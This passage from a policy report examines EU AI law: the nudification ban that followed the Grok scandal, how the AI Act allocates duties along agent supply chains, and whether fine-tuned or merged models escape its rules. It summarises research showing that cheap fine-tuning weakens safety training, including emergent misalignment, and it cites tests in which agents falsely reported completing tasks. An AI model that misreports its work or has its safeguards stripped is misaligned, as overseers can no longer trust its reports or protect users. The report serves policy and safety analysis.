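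Those low scores partly reflect the choice of regimes. The six exclude machinery law and vehicle type approval, which both exist to control what machines do. The book also finds that sector-specific laws can reach further than general AI laws. In finance, for example, US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. The average of 0.8 for action is therefore evidence about general AI and data laws, but a poor guide to all the law that applies to a forklift or a car.

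The eight layers also leave out part of what the critics complain about, because neither modification nor computing infrastructure has a separate layer. Without one for modification, a law could score 3 for the model while barely affecting someone who fine-tunes it.

### The Grok scandal

The EU's newest output-related rule bans certain AI systems, which shows why the layers are hard to separate in practice. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Users had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

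In January 2026, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on tools that undress people in photographs. X announced changes to limit fake intimate images, but they did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. A restriction in the system layer protects people only if it covers every route to the model.

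EU law already applied to part of the problem. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, covers Grok as a feature of X, and the Commission opened an investigation that January. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Act does not cover a separate "nudify" app that is neither a platform nor a search engine. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the new law, said people had perceived "a lacuna in the law", Euronews (2026) reported.

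Legislators filled the gap by adding a prohibition to the AI Act in the same package that postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026.

### What the ban attaches to

The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Its scope depends on what a system produces, but the legal duties fall on those who supply or use the system.

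A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system intended to make such material, such as an app advertised as able to undress women in photographs. A provider can also break the rule with a general-purpose image generator, if the prohibited material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no "significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

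A system like Grok falls under this second test. One prohibited image that gets past strong safeguards would not by itself put the provider in breach. But a provider with weak safeguards could be in breach before anyone had made such an image, because the offence is placing the system on the market. A removal duty, unlike this ban, begins only when the harmful image exists.

The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, list measures a provider might take. They come from several layers:

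| Layer | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|
| Weights | Removing harmful training data; training the model to refuse |
| System | Checks on users' requests; restrictions on use; detection of abuse |
| Output | Classifying and filtering what the model produces |

The provider may choose among these measures, as long as they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This flexibility makes sense because the best safeguard depends on how the provider releases the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can filter every output, but one that publishes the weights cannot, so it has to rely more on measures taken during training. According to the recitals, what is reasonable may differ for open-source releases. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

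Whether a deployer breaks the rule depends on its purpose. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator to make furniture advertisements does not break the rule, even if the generator accidentally produces a prohibited image. The studio does break it by making such an image deliberately, whether or not the provider had good safeguards. Someone who makes such an image at home for private reasons is not a deployer, although criminal law may still apply.

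The content must also meet a fairly strict definition. A realistic picture that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent falls outside the ban because it does not reveal intimate parts. Cartoons are also outside it, as are edits that do not change the degree of exposure, such as a new background. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had supported a ban but warned that it must spare legitimate uses. The final text allows systems that reliably obtain the depicted person's consent, and the recitals leave room for emergency medical uses when a patient cannot consent.

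The penalties show that legislators took the ban more seriously than the duty to mark synthetic content. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for breaching the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark synthetic content is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million for the first and €30 million for the second.

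Until final guidance or court decisions clarify the ban, providers have to judge for themselves what counts as reasonable and adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Britain has chosen to criminalise making or supplying such tools, and the Home Office advises police on these offences in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

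### Early enforcement

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported.

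That weakness matters more for small apps than for Grok. The amended Act gives the Commission power over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, so it can act against an assistant inside X, while national authorities generally supervise stand-alone apps. An anonymous operator outside the EU is also harder to fine than a large company with European offices and customers.

The companies that help users find these apps may be easier to reach. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were stopping such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). An app store can remove an app from phones' main source of software, even though it doesn't train the model or make the image. It can't remove a website that people visit directly.

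### When the content is the harm

The best argument for regulating outputs is that some content is itself harmful. A fake nude image of a real person does harm without any machine acting on it, whereas an independent brake can still prevent an injury after the forklift's detector has failed. The EU's recitals describe such images as sexual violence and abuse in their own right. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann add that they overwhelmingly affect women and have a "silencing effect" that limits women's participation in democratic life.

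In Srivastava and Sah's formula, this means the second term, the probability that a failure leads to harm, is close to 1. No driver or brake can intervene at a later step, so prevention has to come at the output or earlier. After that, the only option is to reduce severity by limiting how many people see the image and for how long.

This argument supports some output rules better than others. A label is a reasonable remedy for a fake video of a politician, because the harm depends on people believing the video. A label does little for someone shown in a fake nude image, because the humiliation is much the same even when every viewer knows the image is fake. The useful rules for that person are those that stop the image from being made or get it taken down.

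Preventing the harm may take less work in the underlying model than at the output. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes tools ranging from apps that advertise sexualised images of real people to general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. The developer of a general image model may be able to protect many of the products built on it by removing sexual images from the training data, whereas each product's maker would have to build and maintain its own filter. But removing those images could also make the model worse for lawful uses, such as medical illustration, and a filter can be more selective.

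Removal duties remain useful even if providers do all this well. They apply regardless of who made the image or what software produced it, so a victim can have it taken down without first tracing it to a model.

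## How does the EU AI Act divide responsibility?

The AI Act's longest list of duties falls on companies that supply or use AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate list, which depends on how capable the model is rather than what it is used for. Rules about outputs make up a small part of the Act. Many products involve both an AI system and a general-purpose model. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the firm has duties for the tool and the other company has duties for the model.

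### Systems and their purpose

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 because of its intended use, whatever its underlying technology. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) compares two agents that both consist of a language model with access to software tools. One screens CVs and must meet all the high-risk requirements, while the other summarises meeting notes and must meet only the transparency rules of Article 50.

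A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite appearing in Annex III, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system. It cannot use this exception if the system profiles people.

A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own legislation requires an independent body to assess the product. Annex I lists that legislation in two sections. Section A includes medical devices, lifts and toys, whose makers must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. Section B includes cars and aircraft. The AI Act's safety requirements do not apply directly to these products, so any equivalent duties must come from the products' own legislation.

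The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also required the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where Section A products may skip AI Act requirements because their own legislation protects people equally well.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, an AI system does not qualify merely because it sits inside a regulated product. In a lift, for example, a system that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but one that predicts which floor the lift should wait at is not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

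Because the Act classifies systems by purpose, its heaviest duties fall on a company that knows what the system will do. The developer of a general language model often does not know this. The weakness is that providers describe the purpose themselves, and the provider of a general-purpose agent has a reason to describe it vaguely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address this problem. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

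Honest providers may also struggle to classify their systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from March 2023, before legislators agreed on the final text, so the share may be lower now.

### Models and their capability

Duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of how the models are eventually used. Under Article 53, the developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

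Systemic risk means large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes it when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

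6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

and the model exceeds the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens it would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations and stay just below, though the two versions might perform almost equally well. The presumption is therefore only a starting point. A developer can contest it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Nannini and colleagues note that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

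Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test a model as part of an agent that uses tools, not only on single requests. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta the main holdout. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Code lets developers choose the measures they consider appropriate. The Code lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify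 them and monitor incidents, but makes none of them mandatory.

### Duties before and after release

The table gives the main duties on both tracks, with the relevant articles.

| Party | Before release or first use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks (9); check training and test data (10); write technical documentation (11); build in logging (12); write instructions (13); design for human oversight (14); achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15); complete the conformity assessment (43) | Monitor the system in use (72); report serious incidents (73) |
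| Deployer of a high-risk system | Assign competent, trained people to oversee it (26); in some cases, assess effects on fundamental rights (27) | Follow the instructions; monitor the system; keep logs; suspend use if a risk appears (26) |
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content (53) | Keep the documentation up to date (53) |
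| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Notify the Commission (52); evaluate the model and reduce its risks (55) | Continue to assess risks; report serious incidents (55) |

The Act assigns most of the work to the system's provider, before release. Nannini and colleagues expect the great majority of Annex III providers to assess their own compliance, since only biometric systems need an independent assessment. After release, Article 73 normally requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

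Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Medicare break-in happened before release. The duties for models start earlier than those for systems. A developer must notify the Commission when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from release and use. It is less clear how far these duties bind a developer that keeps a model for internal research and never releases it.

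### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with companies further down the supply chain. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it, and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.
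- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer does this if it buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank job applicants.

A manufacturer that sells a Section A product under its own name, with a high-risk AI system as a safety component, also counts as that system's provider. Developers who fine-tune general-purpose models face a separate test based on computing power.

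The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. The Omnibus made this duty more specific by requiring the original provider to disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, to give targeted access for testing, and to hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance.

The original provider can avoid this duty entirely by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption protects a company from having to support uses it never wanted. But the employer in the office-assistant example could then have to complete a full conformity assessment without any right to the information it needs.

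Article 25(4) also gives component suppliers duties. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, notes that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and that the parties must still protect trade secrets.

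The Omnibus lets authorities punish breaches of both duties, to help a successor and to make a written agreement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A supplier that refuses to explain its component therefore risks a fine as well as the loss of a customer.

### What applies now, and who enforces it

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current timetable is as follows.

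| Date | Rules that take effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules in Article 50; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
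| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products in Annex I |

Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. An employer that uses an agent to screen CVs today has no duty under the AI Act to assign a trained overseer, and the agent's supplier has no duty to make a written agreement with the companies that provide the agent's tools. Articles 72 and 73 also have little practical effect until the high-risk classification applies.

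Many systems will also be exempt after those dates, because the high-risk rules will cover a system that is already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases a CV-screening agent in November 2027 could leave it unchanged for years without complying. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The exemption may matter less for agents than for other software because developers update agents often, but it would also give providers a reason to avoid safety improvements large enough to count as a significant design change.

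The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gives it exclusive power over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok, and over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions for the second group include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can demand information and access to systems, inspect business premises, order companies to keep data, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. To make a company cooperate, it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an average turnover of €10 million a day, that would be up to €500,000 a day.

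National authorities supervise most other systems, so which authority supervises a system can depend on who made its model. If OpenAI sells an office agent running on its own model, the AI Office is responsible. If a small firm sells a similar agent running on the same model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. The two authorities would need to cooperate to investigate a fault involving both the agent and the model.

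### A hiring agent with borrowed tools

A hypothetical example shows how these duties apply when an agent depends on several companies. It is set after December 2027, and every system in it is new enough for the high-risk rules to apply. A hospital buys a recruitment agent from a vendor, which built it on another developer's general-purpose model. The vendor tested the agent with five tools, including a calendar and an email account. The hospital then connects three more: a translation service, a commercial database of professional licences, and an AI service that scores written tests.

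A nurse who trained abroad applies for a job. The translation service gives the wrong name for her qualification, so the database finds no matching licence. The agent treats the missing licence as disqualifying and sends her a rejection. No one at the hospital sees the steps in between.

The model's developer must tell the vendor about the model's limitations. The vendor must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 for the agent, because recruitment is an Annex III use. The test-scoring company is also the provider of a high-risk system, since it sells an AI service for recruitment. The hospital has a deployer's duties under Article 26.

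The two companies whose tools produced the mistake have almost no responsibility under the Act, because the database contains no AI and the translation service has no high-risk purpose. Nannini and colleagues write that suppliers of tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories. This is true of suppliers of ordinary databases and online services, but it is too strong for suppliers such as the test-scoring company, whose tools are themselves high-risk AI systems.

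Article 25(4) does not fill this gap. It covers tools and services of any kind, but it requires an agreement between the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system, which here is the vendor. The hospital chose the database, possibly without the vendor's knowledge. Nannini and colleagues identify an even harder case, in which an agent finds a tool in an online registry while it is working. There is no contract because nobody knew beforehand that the agent would use the tool. Article 72 requires the vendor, where relevant, to analyse how its agent interacts with other AI systems, but it gives the vendor no way to make those systems' suppliers cooperate.

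The hospital may also no longer be only a deployer. If the vendor's conformity assessment covered just the five original tools, connecting three more might be a substantial modification, which would make the hospital the provider. It would then have to assess a complex agent, which few hospitals could do. If the vendor planned for customers to add tools and documented the risks, the vendor would remain the provider and be responsible for combinations of tools it had never tested. The number of AI systems can also be disputed. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that delegates work to three specialised agents. Together, these agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the specialised agents are also on the market separately.

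Testing every combination in advance is impractical. Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent with k tools can take up to k^n different paths through a task of n steps. For a six-step task, five tools allow 5^6 = 15,625 paths and eight tools allow 8^6 = 262,144. About 94% of the paths with eight tools include at least one tool that the vendor never tested. These figures are upper limits, because an agent would never take most of the paths and a tester could group similar ones. Still, with so many untested paths, a conformity assessment of the original agent provides little evidence about the one the hospital runs.

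Agents can also change without new tools. An agent that remembers past cases might gradually learn to prefer applicants from certain schools, even if nobody changes its weights. The Act's definition of substantial modification works best for distinct events, such as software updates, so it is unclear when gradual drift would require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent could not meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace its drift. They called this the current legal position in April 2026, but the Omnibus has since delayed the requirements for Annex III systems until December 2027. Their conclusion is an interpretation of the Act that no court has yet tested.

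### How the gap might be closed

Nannini and colleagues mostly propose work for providers. A provider should first list everything the agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and whom it can affect. It should enforce limits in the tools' interfaces rather than in written instructions, which the model may ignore. For example, an agent that summarises email should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The provider should also save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules to detect drift and decide whether a new assessment is due.

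These measures would help with the nurse's application. The vendor could let customers connect only approved tools, and approve a tool only after its supplier had signed the agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The hospital would lose some flexibility, and a tool could still make mistakes, but someone would have checked how the agent responds when a licence is missing. The vendor could do this without a change in the law.

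Nannini and colleagues also call for standards for assessing a group of cooperating agents as a single unit, and for a common list of the risks that arise when several companies' systems interact. They want the Commission to adapt the rules on conformity assessment before the first disputes arise. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Nannini and colleagues found no deadline for these guidelines and no sign that they would cover agents.

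Reed and colleagues would place more of the burden on suppliers, since companies that use AI, such as banks, cannot control risks from elsewhere in the supply chain. One remedy is to regulate contracts. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms that outsource computing to obtain promises from their suppliers, such as access to data and premises and cooperation with the regulator, so suppliers began to offer standard terms for financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist similar terms, because they cannot predict what an agent will do and so hesitate to make promises about it.

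Another remedy is to regulate the suppliers directly. Since 2025, the British Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves each year, rehearse incidents and submit to the regulator's review. This could work for the few developers whose models many banks use. It would not cover the translation service in the nurse's case, which is too small for its failure to affect more than its customers' decisions.

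Reed and colleagues also propose that regulators judge an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation, and that overseers have access to logs while the agent is running. The hospital's agent would probably fail the human standard, since a competent recruiter would have asked the nurse about her licence before rejecting her.

### What oversight and liability already cover

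Existing duties cover part of the gap, even if the Act was not written with agents in mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the task is to make these duties work across supply chains, not to create accountability from nothing. *The Conscience Fallacy* also credits the Act with following an action from provider to deployer to overseer.

Article 14 is the most useful provision for the nurse. It requires the vendor to design the agent so that people can understand its limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, override its decisions and stop it. Nannini and colleagues argue that a person should confirm an agent's actions in advance, rather than only check them afterwards, when the actions are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk. The hospital can reverse a rejection until it fills the post, so the vendor might decide that a daily review is enough. Either check could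 catch the mistake if the overseer can see why the agent rejected the nurse.

That condition is hard to meet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a supervisor may see only the final result when the important event was an earlier tool call. The agent's account may also be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the underlying system showed they had not. A useful log therefore has to record what the database returned as well as the agent's explanation.

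Researchers disagree about how much Article 26 requires of the hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues consider its duties weak. The hospital must assign competent overseers and follow the vendor's instructions, but in their reading the Act does not clearly oblige it to put the vendor's oversight measures into practice. A court could reasonably take a stricter view, because the instructions must describe those measures and the hospital must follow the instructions. Reed and colleagues emphasise the firmer duty to suspend the system when there is reason to think it poses a risk. They also identify a perverse incentive for deployers to monitor little, so that they can claim ignorance of problems they would otherwise have to act on.

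Data protection law may help the nurse more than the AI Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the processing. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority that an agent's autonomy does not change this. In an earlier case, an automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence. The hospital could not escape responsibility by blaming the agent or the database, and the GDPR allows people to claim compensation for harm from unlawful processing.

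The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will help other victims. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, although the defendant can rebut the presumption. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements could trigger this presumption, but only once those requirements apply.

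The Directive also covers makers of defective components, which suits products with long supply chains. But the manufacturer of the whole product is responsible for a component only if it integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. A vendor whose agent accepts any tool may therefore avoid liability for a defective tool that a customer connected, and the victim would have to claim against the tool's maker.

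The Directive also limits compensation to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Someone whose AI assistant deletes their family photographs might have a claim, but the nurse would not, because the Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, such as lost wages. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent that uses outdated data and costs a client money, but the Directive would not cover that loss either, because it is purely financial.

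The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in October 2025. Victims whose losses fall outside product liability and data protection law must therefore rely on whichever of the 27 member states' national laws applies.

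## Do fine-tuned and merged models escape the rules?

Most modified models fall outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company that changes someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the change required a very large amount of computing power, and few modifications come close. The rules for AI systems still apply if the modified model becomes part of one, such as a hiring tool. But many modified models are released on their own, and even a change that takes little computing power can undo much of the original developer's safety training.

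### How people change the weights

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in these tables. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. It keeps the original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction, so that the model uses

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product is the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B and A make up the adapter, which people can publish separately for others to add to their own copy of the model.

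Merging needs no training at all. Someone takes a base model with weights W₀ and two or more fine-tuned versions of it, W₁ and W₂, and calculates

W(merged) = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

Each difference captures what one version learned in fine-tuning, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each difference to include. A clinic's software supplier might combine a version tuned on medical questions with one tuned on German.

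Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that merging works mainly because versions of the same base model stay close to one another. Under some simplifying assumptions, the performance lost by averaging two models is at most proportional to the square of the distance between their weights, so models twice as far apart could lose four times as much. This limit applies to whatever error the training was meant to reduce. It doesn't guarantee safety, and parts that pass safety tests separately can fail when combined.

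### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a fine-tuning job that cost less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

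*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) measured this accidental damage in four small open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on school maths problems and, separately, on biomedical questions. They then gave the models a standard set of harmful requests and had another AI model judge which answers were unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The "repaired" columns show it after a treatment the researchers developed.

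| Model | Original | Maths | Maths, repaired | Biomedical | Biomedical, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

Unsafe answers became more common in all eight cases, by between 6 and 23 percentage points. The training data contained nothing harmful, and the models got better at their new tasks. Llama-3.1's score on the maths test, for instance, rose from 73.8% to 78.2%. A company that tested only maths would have had no reason to suspect a problem. All four models are small and several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

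Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so even carefully inspecting the code alone would not have predicted the result.

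### Merging can work in either direction

The repair in the table is a form of merging. Djuhera and colleagues first trained a separate adapter on examples of safe answers. They then checked the fine-tuned adapter block by block and mixed in the safe weights only where fine-tuning had moved away from the model's safety training. This reduced unsafe answers in all eight cases, and in six of them the repaired model did better than the original. Accuracy on the new task fell little or not at all. The merging step runs on an ordinary processor, and a modifier can reuse the safe adapter for other tasks.

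Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, used merging to reduce overconfidence. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests also tends to make it overconfident, so they blended models trained this way with the untuned base models they came from. In the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a blend with 10% of the base model raised accuracy on a difficult knowledge test from 43.1% to 45.0%. It also cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.45 to 0.28, but made the model worse at following instructions.

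The same proportion had a large effect on one of the two safety tests. Qwen2.5's score on ToxiGen, which uses hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, fell from 82.8 to 58.1, where higher is safer. A second model's score fell from 86.4 to 58.2. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in areas such as biological weapons, changed much less, from 58.4 to 62.1 for Qwen2.5 and from 56.4 to 58.3 for the other model.

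The stable WMDP scores are limited evidence of safety, because WMDP tests a model's knowledge, whereas safety training mostly affects which requests it refuses. A model could stop refusing requests altogether and still get the same score. ToxiGen is also a limited measure of safety, because its creators designed the data for detecting hate speech, and a model that detects less of it will not necessarily write more. Hu and colleagues conclude that no merged model was less safe than the public base model. That is only roughly true of Qwen2.5, whose merged models all scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

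Merging restored safeguards in one study and weakened them in the other, yet both used about the same tiny amount of computation. A regulator who knew only how much computation a modifier had used could not have told the two cases apart.

### The one-third rule

The EU's main test is nonetheless how much computing power the modification used. The AI Act recognises that people may turn existing models into new ones by modifying them, but it does not specify when this makes the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

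At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

and the line is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. The table compares some modifications of this model with the line.

| Modification | Operations | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two fine-tuned versions | about 5 × 10^10 | 5 trillion times less |
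| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 500,000 times less |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 5,000 times less |
| Fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | equal |

Ten million tokens is roughly the length of 75 novels, which is plenty for many specialised uses. A modifier would need 500,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Merging takes only about six arithmetic operations per weight, so it adds almost nothing towards that threshold.

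If a modifier does not know how much computation the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the Act's general thresholds. This gives a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For the 8-billion-weight model, the substitute is about a seventh of the threshold based on the developer's actual computation, but still almost 70,000 times the computation needed to fine-tune it on 10 million tokens.

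The Commission wanted a high threshold for treating modifiers as providers. It writes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use more computing power in future. Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that the vast majority can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Setting the threshold relative to the original model also avoids penalising people who work on small models, because the same fine-tuning data requires less computation on a smaller model.

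A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, and its copyright policy needs to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties for such models.

### How firm is the line?

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also revise the guidelines without new legislation, but it doesn't seem to have changed this rule so far. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which reviews that summer's amendments and guidance, mentions no change to the treatment of modifiers.

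Two parts of the rule can conflict. Suppose someone uses a few hours of computing time to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with systemic risk. This might significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is one of the Commission's three grounds for treating a modifier as a provider, but it would take far less than a third of the original computation. Because the guidelines call the one-third criterion "indicative", the Commission could argue that such a person is a provider anyway. The FAQ makes that argument harder, since it describes the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those in which a modification exceeds the one-third threshold.

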